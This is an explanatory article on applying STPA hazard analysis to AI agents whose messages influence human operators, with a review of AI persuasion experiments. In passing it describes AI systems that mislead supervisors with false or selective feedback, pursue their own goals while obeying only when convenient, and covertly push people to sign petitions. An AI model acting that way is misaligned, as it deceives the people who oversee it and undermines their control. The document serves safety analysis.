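# Does classifying messages by the beliefs they produce miss effects that work through emotion, commitment or instruction?

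## What does it mean to classify a message by the belief it produces?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. People, programs and organisations act on a process to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. Engineers apply STPA to aircraft, cars and chemical plants, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) specifies what an analyst must do to carry it out.

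Safety analysts have also begun to apply STPA to AI systems. An AI agent that works alongside people affects the process largely through what it tells them, so an analyst can treat the agent as a controller and its messages as control actions, then look for the unsafe ones. Because a message can say anything, the analyst needs to sort messages into a manageable number of kinds. One proposal is to sort them by the mistaken belief each would produce in the reader. This may be incomplete, since people sometimes act out of fear, loyalty, habit or obedience.

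### Losses, hazards and the control loop

An STPA study starts from losses. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as involving anything of value that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, such as human life, property, a mission or sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Engineers can control a toxic release but not the wind, which may determine whether it reaches a town, so the release is the hazard.

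Suppose a plant operator controls valve 3, which feeds tank B. If valve 3 is open while tank B is full, the tank overflows and may injure people nearby. The injury is the loss, and the valve being open while the tank is full is the hazard. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the operator must not let valve 3 be open while tank B is full. The plant is invented, but overfilling is a real danger. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recalls the explosion at the Texas City refinery, where the emergency relief system did not allow for the large release of liquid that an overfilled tower could cause, and the control board did not give operators accurate information.

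The analyst next draws the control structure, a map of who controls what. A controller sends control actions down to a process or another controller and receives feedback from it. Each controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model holds what Leveson and Thomas call the controller's "internal beliefs" about the process, its surroundings and other relevant parts of the system. The control algorithm determines how the controller acts on those beliefs. In a person, the process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm consists of goals, procedures and decision-making. The operator's process model might include the belief that tank B is half empty, and the control algorithm might include a rule to check the level twice before opening valve 3.

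A false belief in the process model can destroy a system even when every part works as designed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, within the limits that the designers had set, and the footpad sensors sent a brief signal. The software took the signal for a touchdown, and this one error in its process model led it to shut off the descent engines, as its specification required. The lander was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the ground at around 50 miles per hour.

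### Four ways for a control action to be unsafe

A control action is unsafe only when it leads to a hazard in a particular context. Opening valve 3, for example, is the operator's job on most nights. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | The operator and valve 3 |
|---|---|
| Not giving the control action leads to a hazard | The operator does not close valve 3 when tank B becomes full |
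| Giving it leads to a hazard | The operator opens valve 3 while tank B is full |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator opens valve 3 before draining tank B |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator holds valve 3 open after tank B has filled |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", and Thomas draws the reasoning as a diagram. It shows a safe command as a block on a timeline, with a proper start, end and size. A controller can go wrong in only four ways: (1) leaving the block out, (2) putting one where none belongs or making it the wrong size, (3) shifting its start, or (4) shifting its end. Too much, too little and the wrong direction all count as versions of the second type in the table.

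That is a strong result, but it covers only how an action can be unsafe. The method deliberately treats the operator's reasons for opening the valve separately. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to include the true state of the system in an unsafe control action and leave out the controller's beliefs. Analysts should therefore write "The operator opens valve 3 while tank B is full" rather than "The operator opens valve 3 in the mistaken belief that tank B is empty", which mixes a cause into the description of the act. Mistaken beliefs are among several causes considered in a later step, which is not claimed to be complete. The handbook describes its most detailed model of what goes wrong inside human and automated controllers as "almost surely incomplete". Sorting messages by the beliefs they cause belongs to this later step, so the completeness proof does not cover it.

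### Why messages strain the method

A valve command has two values, open and close, so an analyst can go through the contexts one by one. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes the standard tool for this. The analyst makes a separate context table for each control action, fills it with combinations of the variables in the controller's process model, and decides whether the action is hazardous in each combination. The number of rows is the product of the numbers of values the variables can take. If the only variables that matter are whether tank B is full and whether its drain pump is running, there are 2 × 2 = 4 contexts. Two commands and four types of unsafe control action then give at most 32 questions, which an analyst can answer in an afternoon.

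If the control action is a message of twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. The usual treatment of commands with adjustable settings, such as a braking command that can be too strong or too weak, does not help much either, because a message like "Tank B is empty" has no strength or direction to vary.

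*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what tends to happen instead. It applies STPA to an AI coding agent in a generic AI company. In the analysis, a software engineer can control the agent by killing an instance, changing its permissions, or sending "chat commands", a category that covers everything the engineer might type. The table lists chat commands as unsafe when the engineer sends none although the agent is not completing the task as specified, sends them to an agent that is working normally, or sends them too early or too late. The duration column is blank. The entries cover whether and when the engineer sends a command, but not what the command says.

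These messages run from a person to a machine, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately chose a high level of abstraction, so the omission is not a mistake. STPA has no procedure for coming up with the contents of messages, but it can express them once someone has thought of them. For example, "the agent reports that tank B is empty while tank B is full" is a well-formed unsafe control action of the second type.

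It is not clear, to begin with, whether the agent's messages are control actions. In a control structure, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards, and Leveson and Thomas warn in their handbook that being able to influence someone is not the same as controlling them. Control involves purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, and it usually goes with supervision and authority. An operator who supervises an agent would ordinarily receive "Tank B is empty" as feedback. An agent that selects what to tell the operator in order to get a transfer finished is harder to place, because it acts towards a goal but may have no authority. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to worry much about the distinction, because an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will meet the same scenarios later, when looking at missing or delayed feedback. This is more reassuring for a level report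 than for a plea or a reminder, which may be on time and accurate and still move the operator to open the valve.

### Sorting messages by the flaw they cause

The possible contents of a message are endless, so belief-based classification sorts messages by what the reader comes to believe. If the operator acts on a process model, a message matters through its effect on that model, and there are far fewer ways for a model to be wrong than there are ways to write a sentence.

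The analyst starts from an unsafe act by the recipient, here opening valve 3 while tank B is full, and asks what the operator would have to believe for that act to look sensible. Each mistaken belief that would make it look sensible defines a class, which contains every message that would produce that belief, whatever its wording. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) similarly extended STPA to explain why unsafe behaviour may appear appropriate to the person at the controls, and tried the extension on pilots' handling of aircraft pitch in scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. The analyst sorts the agent's control actions by the same beliefs that STPA uses to explain the operator's unsafe act.

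Each class combines a kind of flaw with the subject of the belief. A workable list of flaws is false, missing, outdated and overconfident. The handbook suggests many subjects, including current states, dynamic behaviour, predictions, other controllers and the environment. Most of them fit under four headings: the state of the process, its behaviour, its surroundings and other controllers. Four flaws and four subjects make sixteen classes. Here are four of them for valve 3.

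| Flaw | Subject | The operator's process model |
|---|---|---|
| False | State of the process | Tank B is empty, when it is full |
| Missing | Surroundings | Nothing about the repair crew working below tank B |
| Outdated | Other controllers | A colleague has the drain open, as was true an hour ago |
| Overconfident | Behaviour of the process | Tank B is certain to drain faster than valve 3 can fill it |

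The agent itself counts among the other controllers, and mistaken beliefs about an AI system can cause many problems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe several in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A human controller who underestimates an AI system gives it safeguards that suit a weaker one. A controller who overestimates it relies on it for work beyond its abilities. Another still assumes that the system's operating conditions resemble its training data after they have changed, and does not notice that the safety procedures no longer apply. The paper does not discuss messages, but a message could cause any of these errors. For example, an agent that reports only its successes would encourage a controller to overestimate it.

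The scheme has three strengths. First, a message's phrasing doesn't affect its class, so a curt report, a chatty one and a doctored log all fall under "false belief about the state of the process" if each leaves the operator thinking that tank B is empty. Second, the scheme covers true messages as well as false ones. Leveson and Thomas mention sensors that report correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when an aircraft's wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. "The gauge on tank B reads zero" can mislead in the same way if the gauge is broken. Third, each class converts easily into a requirement. If the danger is a false belief about the level, the plant can fit a second gauge that the agent cannot alter and require the operator to read it.

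Classifying messages by the beliefs they produce also fits what accident investigators report. Leveson argues that operators now supervise automation instead of working equipment directly, and that their errors now come less from random slips than from confusion about the current state of the system. She expects AI in process control to make such problems worse. Her argument makes beliefs a sensible place to start, but because it rests on studies of particular accidents rather than a count of causes, it cannot show what share of unsafe acts begins with a mistaken belief.

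### Seven messages about one valve

Suppose tank B is full and an AI agent is helping the operator schedule the night's transfers. Each of the following messages could lead to valve 3 being opened.

1. A false report: "Tank B is empty."
2. A warning about the consequences of delay, true in every particular and worded to frighten.
3. A request to open the valve, from an agent that has given the operator weeks of friendly support.
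4. A reminder that the operator promised to finish the transfer tonight.
5. "The valve opens in five minutes unless you stop it."
6. "Open valve 3 now."
7. "Output comes first tonight, skip the second level check."

Belief-based classification was made for messages like the false report, which belongs in the top row of the table of flaws and can be remedied by an independent reading of the level. None of the other messages contains a false claim about tank B. The warning and the reminder are accurate. The request relies on a relationship. The five-minute notice is a true statement about a default, the option that takes effect if the operator does nothing. It leads to a different type of unsafe act from the rest, because the operator goes wrong by failing to give a command. "Open valve 3 now" is an order, and orders are neither true nor false. The message about output changes the operator's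 goal and way of deciding without altering the facts.

A defender of the scheme could try to explain each of these cases by a mistaken or missing belief. Perhaps the frightened operator overestimates the cost of waiting, the befriended operator overestimates the agent's reliability, and the obedient operator assumes that somebody has checked the tank. Someone who skips the second check lacks a belief that the check would have supplied. Some of these explanations may well be right, but they are claims about what goes on in people's minds, and an explanation isn't more likely to be true because an analyst can easily think of it.

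### Two senses of complete

Whether the scheme is complete depends on whether one wants coverage or guidance from it. It provides coverage if every harmful message has a class, and guidance if an analyst can tell from a message's class what to fix.

Coverage is the easier of the two to achieve, because classes can be defined more broadly. An analyst could file all seven messages under "the operator wrongly believed that opening valve 3 was the right thing to do", but that label doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. Suppose that the operator knows tank B is full, remembers the promise and opens the valve anyway. If the analyst files the reminder as a cause of false belief, the plant installs another level gauge, which shows the operator what they already knew. A rule that agents may not ask operators for promises about production might have helped.

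Guidance is the sense that matters in hazard analysis, because analysts look for causes in order to derive requirements and design changes. Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario is unfinished if it says only that the operator lacked the right feedback, because nobody can prevent inadequate feedback without understanding the reasons for it. The same standard applies to a class of messages. There is some room for disagreement about which class is right, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different hazards. Disagreement over a label is a problem mainly when the labels lead to different repairs, such as a gauge and a rule about promises.

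### The correction test

To tell the cases apart, this reference uses its own working test from here on, which is not part of STPA. The test is whether the unsafe act would stop if the recipient were given the true facts about the process and nothing else changed.

If the operator is relying on the false report, telling them that tank B is full will keep valve 3 shut. With the promise, the effect of that correction depends on the operator. One who had lost track of the level will stop, but one who knew the level and felt bound by the promise will carry on, since they were not relying on a mistaken belief about the process. An act that continues after correction is therefore good evidence that the remedy is something other than better information.

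The condition "change nothing else" is important but hard to meet in a real trial. A correction from a shift supervisor also carries the supervisor's authority. A correction that takes ten minutes to arrive gives a frightened person time to calm down. If the operator then leaves the valve alone, the reason may be the authority or the delay rather than the facts.

The test has a deeper weakness in the opposite direction, because true facts may stop an act that no false belief caused. Suppose an operator reads "Open valve 3 now" and opens it without thinking about tank B, but would have refused if told the tank was full. The correction works even though the operator had no false belief about the level. It gives the operator a reason to disobey without removing the reason to obey. One can reply that the operator had a missing belief, and that missing beliefs are among the classes. But belief-based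 classification sorts messages by the flaw each would cause, and this belief was missing before the order arrived. When a correction stops an act, then, the analyst learns that information would be an effective safeguard, but still has to find out what the message did.

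## Does hazard analysis trace unsafe actions only to mistaken beliefs?

STPA itself does not trace unsafe actions only to mistaken beliefs. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might behave unsafely: the controller fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, it receives an unsafe control input from another controller, or its process model is inadequate. Only the process model consists of beliefs. Belief-based classification comes from STPA but uses only this one of its four causes. A message that works through one of the others cannot be classified unless an analyst can restate its effect as a belief.

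### Late brakes and an incomplete procedure

Leveson and Thomas take many of their examples from an aircraft's brake control unit, a computer that can apply the brakes automatically after touchdown. If the crew has armed the unit, its brake command could still be missing or late as the aircraft rolls down the runway. The unit may have broken or lost power. It may work but take too long to process data, which counts as an inadequate control algorithm. Or its process model may be wrong. Wheel-speed signals can drop to zero briefly during anti-skid operation, so the unit registers the aircraft as stopped. On a wet runway, the wheels may hydroplane and turn too slowly to indicate a landing, so the unit registers the aircraft as still in flight. A better landing sensor would help in the last case but not with slow processing.

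An example with a flight crew is closer to the problem of messages. The wheel brakes behave abnormally and the crew receives a fault indication, but they leave the control unit on because the operating procedures contained no instruction to switch it off when that indication appears. The obvious repair is to add that instruction, and a second warning light would add little. Leveson and Thomas classify the case as a problem with the control algorithm, though one could argue that the crew also lacked a belief, since pilots who understood what a faulty unit might do could have switched it off without being told.

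Training, procedures and past experience all shape a person's control algorithm. The algorithm can be flawed as specified, the person can carry it out wrongly, or it can become inadequate as circumstances change. For security studies, the handbook adds the question of whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. Message analysts should ask this too, because telling someone to skip a check is an easy way to introduce a flaw.

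Unsafe control inputs get the briefest treatment of the four. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to have already found them when listing the unsafe control actions of the other controllers. This works well for a chain of machines, but when an AI agent instructs a human operator, it records the agent's dangerous order without explaining why the operator obeyed. Sometimes people obey because a rule requires it. Pilots must follow the instructions of TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, and the handbook notes that TCAS therefore controls the pilots in some respects. A plant operator may follow an AI agent's instructions without any such rule.

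### Where the seven messages go

Leveson and Thomas do not discuss messages like the seven about valve 3, so these placements are open to argument.

| Message | Nearest cause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Tank B is empty" | Process model | Good |
| A true warning worded to frighten | Control algorithm | Poor |
| A request from a friendly agent | Control input, or process model if the operator overrates the agent | Partial |
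| A reminder of a promise | Control algorithm | Poor |
| "The valve opens in five minutes unless you stop it" | Control algorithm, or process model if the operator misunderstands the notice | Partial |
| "Open valve 3 now" | Control input | Good |
| "Output comes first tonight, skip the second level check" | Control algorithm, altered by a control input | Good |

A scheme based on beliefs has trouble classifying the order and the change of procedure, but STPA already has categories for them. Fear and promises are hard to classify in either scheme. The nearest STPA label for a frightened operator who skips the second level check is "flawed implementation", because the operator is carrying out a sound rule badly. That label doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. The operator knows the rule and will probably follow it again tomorrow, so retraining would achieve little, but a short delay before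 the valve can open might achieve a lot.

The promise is even harder to fit into the handbook's account. The handbook allows a control algorithm to take account of the controller's previous outputs, and a promise is, loosely, one of the operator's previous outputs. But the flaw it describes here is an algorithm that wrongly assumes that an earlier command succeeded. An operator who remembers a promise correctly has not made that error, and keeping one's word is not a defective rule that the plant's managers would want to remove.

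### How far a belief can stretch

Much in the handbook also favours the belief-based scheme. The process model covers predictions and other controllers as well as the present state of the tank, so a defender of the scheme can count the frightened operator's overestimate of the harm from waiting as a bad prediction. The operator who keeps the promise may be predicting how a supervisor would react to a broken one.

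However, these restatements conflict with the handbook's definition of a flawed process model as one that does not match reality. If the supervisor really will be furious, the operator's prediction is accurate. The analyst has then found a belief that helps to explain the act, but no flaw to correct.

When the controller is a person, the handbook tends to trace unsafe actions to mistaken beliefs. Its appendix on human controllers says that training, written procedures, experience and commands from others all affect what a person does, but it tells the analyst to look for reasons why the controller might be confused about the current context. It also lists complacency and over-reliance on automation among the reasons why mental models may be incorrect, although someone who knows a machine's faults can still rely on it too much out of convenience.

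The distinction between belief and algorithm is not firm even for machines. The brake unit may withhold a command because it wrongly assumes that an earlier command worked and the aircraft is already braking. Leveson and Thomas present this as a common flaw in control algorithms, though it also looks like a false belief about the aircraft. When a person wrongly assumes that a command to "Do X" has taken effect, the appendix describes the same mistake as a faulty update of a mental model.

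A footnote on tuning goes furthest. Many industrial processes use PID controllers, which respond to an error *e*, the gap between a target and a measured value. The output *u* is

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Engineers tune the controller by choosing the constants P, I and D. The footnote treats these constants as beliefs about the dynamics of the process, and bad tuning as incorrect beliefs, although the constants seem to belong to the control algorithm because they determine how the controller responds to a reading.

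A simplified example that keeps only the first term shows why this is reasonable. A pump that can fill or drain tank B adjusts the level once a minute. If each unit of pumping changes the level by *g* metres, an error of *e* becomes (1 − *g*P)*e* after one adjustment. An engineer who believes that *g* is 0.5 can choose P = 2, which would remove the error in one step. If *g* is really 1.25, the factor is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so a level one metre too low becomes 1.5 metres too high, and the error keeps growing with each adjustment. The setting expressed the engineer's false belief about *g*.

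But the setting also depends on what the engineer wants. An engineer who correctly believes that g is 0.5 and prefers a gentle approach will choose P = 1, which halves the error every minute. One who believes that g is 1 and wants the error gone at once will also choose P = 1, so nobody can tell from the setting alone which of them chose it. An analyst can infer a belief from behaviour only by assuming a goal, and this also applies to an operator who opens a valve.

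### Extensions for human controllers

Several researchers have thought that STPA needed a fuller account of people. Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) added two categories of cause to the analysis of human controllers, making five. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, which concerns how beliefs form. The other is the "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is an action that someone's surroundings make possible, and it need not involve any mistake about the process. For example, an agent that places an "open valve 3" button under its message makes the act easier whatever the operator believes about tank B. Thornberry applied the categories to a proposed air traffic manoeuvre, the In-Trail Procedure, and found causes that an earlier STPA study of it had not included.

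France and Thomas intended their extension for industry, and France set it out in a 2017 master's thesis at MIT. France complained that STPA requires analysts to consider how conditions lead to error but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) summarise the extension's three questions, with prompts for the analyst, in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*.

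| Question | Some of the prompts | The operator at valve 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How did the operator choose the action? | Conflicting goals, habits, rules, time pressure, fatigue | Wants to finish the transfer before the shift ends |
| What does the operator know or believe? | State and behaviour of the process, its environment, other controllers | Thinks tank B is half empty |
| How did the operator come to believe it? | Expected feedback, salient signals, effort needed to get information | Read a gauge that had stuck |

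This treats goals and habits separately from beliefs. The prompts about choice also distinguish three modes of decision-making. In skill-based decisions a person may perform a familiar action in the wrong situation, in rule-based decisions they apply a rule, and in knowledge-based decisions they reason from a mental model. Only knowledge-based decisions directly involve beliefs about the process.

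In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), Green, Vernacchia and colleagues consider a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. Mistaken beliefs could easily explain this. The driver may think that the system is on when it has switched itself off, or may not have seen the obstacle. The researchers then ask why the driver might still not brake despite knowing that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted and that an obstacle is in the way.

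Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake can be used while the system is on, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act. The first is a missing belief and the third probably depends on a prediction, so two of the three explanations still depend on beliefs, even though the analysis had already set aside the obvious ones. Choosing to switch the system off needs no mistaken belief, although it could involve one about how long that takes. Green and colleagues also tell analysts to consider the driver's other goals, but their worked answers do not include one.

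Beliefs and decision rules can also combine to produce a single act. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, analyses the crash of Asiana flight 214, in which the pilot at the controls raised the nose while airspeed was low and the engines were idling. In this account, the pilot assumed that a colleague had switched off the flight director, a guidance display, and that the automatic throttle would therefore engage and add thrust. The pilot was also following a rule to pitch up when abandoning a manual approach, which might have been a good rule if thrust had been about to increase.

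The analysis's 25 recommendations address more than the false belief. One is to make the throttle behave consistently. Others are for the airline to remove conflicts that encourage pilots to continue unstable approaches, and to stop using flight data to blame them for abandoned landings. A pilot who fears blame may know exactly how the approach is going, so the policy would still need to change even if the display were better.

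Thomas (2024) makes the separation sharper in a newer procedure for building scenarios, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. Thomas defines a class of scenarios in which an input correctly shows the dangerous context but the controller still acts unsafely. The analyst holds the correct input and unsafe output fixed and asks why the controller would make this decision. Common causes include responsibilities, decision-making, the process model, the interpretation of inputs, the controller's internal state, and other inputs.

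Responsibilities include the end states that a controller is trying to bring about, so goals no longer have to be grouped with ways of deciding. Thomas adds that responsibilities may be fixed by design, selected in real time by an outside control action, or developed by the controller itself. "Output comes first tonight" is a clear example of the second kind. Internal state might cover fear, but the examples are modes of machines, such as a fallback mode in which a controller goes on acting from a different input. They offer little guidance on how to analyse a frightened person.

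This class of scenarios resembles the correction test but is weaker, because the correction test assumes that the person has taken in the true facts. In these scenarios, a correct input may reach an operator who misreads it or trusts a different gauge, so a false belief can still cause the unsafe action.

### Truck drivers who ignored the signs

The port study by Phillips and colleagues applies France's questions to trucks delivering containers to terminals in a busy Dutch port. When a terminal closes because of high winds, an IT failure or a lack of capacity, the trucks waiting outside can block the way to other terminals. Port managers put up signs diverting drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore them. The road layout makes it impossible to force the trucks off the route.

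Phillips and colleagues used port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of port management to identify 92 unsafe control actions and over 400 scenarios that could explain them. They designed only 29 measures to deal with the scenarios, which suggests that a useful classification can be much coarser than a list of everything that might be in someone's mind.

The study lists 22 scenarios for the act of driving to a closed terminal. Most concern what drivers notice, know, believe or hear from others. A driver may not know that the terminal is closed, may think it is about to reopen, or may not believe that the holding area is the quickest way in. In some clear exceptions, drivers queue outside out of habit, take a wrong turn by accident, get stuck behind a blockage, or obey an inspector who sends them to the terminal. None of the 22 mentions a delivery deadline, tiredness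 or the wish to get home, although France's prompts cover goals and fatigue, so including goals in the prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that analysts will write much about them.

Phillips and colleagues think the problem is the underlying picture of a person, which treats people like machines that control a process with an internal algorithm responding to sensors. They argue that emotions, fatigue and ideas about other people's intentions affect people's decisions, as France had also acknowledged, and that people see their surroundings in terms of what matters to them. For example, a driver with a container to deliver sees an open road to the terminal as a chance to get closer to finishing the job.

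They favour instead the "meaning processing" approach of the psychologists Flach and Voorhorst, which treats perception, goals and action as parts of one continuing interaction with the surroundings. They used it to develop new prompts, including one about how a person's emotional or physical state affects the attention they give to their goals. The analysis then included deadlines, the need for rest and worry about the knock-on effects of a late delivery. It also included the possibility that drivers go to the terminal to see for themselves because the signs have been wrong before, in which case another sign, even a truthful one, might not change what they believe.

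This demonstration is useful, but it does not establish why the drivers ignored the signs. Phillips and colleagues had not yet interviewed any drivers, and they produced both sets of explanations themselves. They also used the new prompts second, after thinking about the problem for a good while. They concede that the approach takes more effort and more psychology than France wanted to demand of engineers.

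The new approach also keeps beliefs in the explanation. Phillips and colleagues conclude that, above all, drivers should see that the holding area offers the earliest entry when the terminal reopens. Better information may be enough if the holding area does offer the earliest entry. But if trucks waiting at the gate get in first, the drivers have understood the situation correctly, and the port has to change the order of entry.

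### When the loop contains AI

Barrett and colleagues apply the same division of causes to systems that contain AI. They examine the human controller's algorithm, the controller's process model, the controlled process, and the actuators and sensors that connect them. The AI is part of the controlled process, and people supervise it. Their detailed analysis excludes AI that advises a human controller, so it does not cover an agent that helps run a plant. The AI they describe can mislead its supervisors with false or partial feedback, or overload them with feedback that arrives too fast. They do not consider whether it might also frighten people or ask them for promises.

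They do recognise that people may fail to act on what they know. In one of their scenarios under the control algorithm, the controllers know they ought to shut down or restrict an AI system but are unwilling to, because revenue, essential services or powerful interests depend on it. The correction test gives a clear result here, since the controllers already have the relevant facts.

Their account also includes a psychological form of dependency, in which decision-makers have committed so much money and reputation to a project that they resist acknowledging its problems. This form is partly about belief, as is another scenario they place under the control algorithm, in which regulators relax safety rules because they take a period without accidents as proof that the rules were unnecessary.

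The same cause sometimes appears under two headings. The main discussion lists an AI system that pursues its own goals, and obeys only when this suits it, under the controlled process. The accompanying tables list it as a failure of the controller's process model. Both descriptions can be true, because the system has the wrong goals and its supervisors don't know it. But an engineer following the first would change the system, while one following the second would test it more thoroughly and tell the supervisors the results.

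Where an analysis places dependency also affects the remedy. Leveson and Thomas list over-reliance on automation under mental models, which suggests showing people where the automation fails. Barrett and colleagues illustrate dependency with an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to scan chat messages for bomb threats. The agent makes mistakes, and the human controllers keep using its output instead of correcting how it works. If they haven't noticed the mistakes, an error report could help. If they have noticed but can't monitor the chats without the agent, the agency needs another way to do it.

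## When AI systems change what people do, do they first change what people think?

Hazard analysis allows for messages that work through something other than belief, but it cannot establish how common they are. Experiments can help, because researchers have now had AI models talk with tens of thousands of people and measured both what those people thought afterwards and what they did. If mistaken beliefs explain most harmful messages, we would expect the two measurements to rise and fall together, but they did not in two large experiments on petitions.

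Most of these experiments measure what people think by their attitudes, meaning how they rate their support for something. An operator who rates "running the plant at full output" six out of seven is reporting an attitude, whereas thinking that tank B is empty is a belief. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the results comes from this difference.

### Facts change attitudes

There is good evidence that AI models change attitudes by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, randomly varying the models' instructions. Models told only to be persuasive shifted support by 8.3 percentage points, while models told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Models told to recast an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were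 less persuasive than those told only to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also concluded that their models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

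Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this more directly by slowing the AI down. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and changed attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. People also enjoyed talking to the slower AI less, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. However, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much as their enjoyment.

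The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% otherwise. But a model told to invent information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

These findings fit belief-based classification fairly well, since the models made claims to people, some of them false, and correction looks like a sensible remedy. But the researchers counted the claims in the transcripts without checking which ones the listeners came to believe.

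### Eight ways to get a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied both actions and attitudes in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two experiments with UK adults, with 8,000 and 9,950 responses, and preregistered their main analyses. Each participant rated their support for a real petition on a seven-point scale. The petitions covered subjects such as the treatment of mother pigs, police use of facial recognition, and asylum seekers' right to work.

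Participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that this was its aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, everyone could sign by entering their name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the sponsoring organisation. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

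The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give the sponsoring organisation 8 pence more of their bonus than the control group did.

The first experiment compared five AI models, each instructed in one of three ways: to give facts about the petition's subject, to give facts about the organisation behind it, or to follow one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. The second compared eight strategies from persuasion research. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each strategy would have to change in order to work.

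| Strategy | What the model tried to do | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | Feelings |
| If-then plans | Have the person settle when, where and how they would act | The step from intention to action |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | A belief about oneself |
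| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | A commitment |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | A prediction about one's own feelings |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | Beliefs about the cause |
| Information about impact | Show how single actions lead to measurable results | Beliefs about what the action achieves |
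| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | Any of these |

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy had the largest effect, 23.7 points, followed by if-then plans (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Information about the issue had the smallest, 16.2 points, although it was among the best at changing attitudes. The other four effects were between 16.2 and 20.6 points, and must have averaged about 19 if the groups were equal in size.

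The experiment compared facts about pigs and asylum seekers with all the other strategies, but several of those strategies also aimed to change a belief. Telling people what a signature achieves does this, and so, less obviously, does telling them what kind of person they are or getting them to predict their own regret. The result therefore doesn't show that beliefs are unimportant, because the experiment didn't separate strategies that target beliefs from those that don't.

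### Fifteen conditions and eight

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then asked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They compared both effects with how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they had learned something new. They preregistered these comparisons only for the second experiment.

| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
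|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitude and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Learning and effect on attitude | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

They conclude that AI persuasion seems to change attitudes and actions by different mechanisms, with information driving only the former. The top row is weak evidence for this, because 8 or 15 points cannot fix a correlation with any precision. The standard way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to

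z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of conditions. Converting back gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The true correlation could be zero, or it could be fairly strong. With eight conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 before it counts as statistically significant at all.

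Chance also adds noise to the individual data points. In a group of 1,000 people, the share who sign has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and the best and worst of the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points. This kind of noise tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

The difference between the lower two rows is harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, the same formula gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.96 for learning and attitudes, and −0.62 to 0.39 for learning and signing. These intervals do not overlap, so learning probably tracked attitudes more closely than it tracked signing. In the second experiment the intervals overlap, but the pattern is the same.

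Even a precise correlation of zero would not show whether individual people signed because they had changed their minds, since each point is an average over hundreds of people. Suppose prompt A convinces 10 people in every 100, and all 10 sign because of it. Prompt B convinces the same 10, who again sign, and also 20 others who never give out their email address and so don't sign. B has three times A's effect on attitudes and the same effect on signing, even though every extra signature under either prompt came from someone who was convinced.

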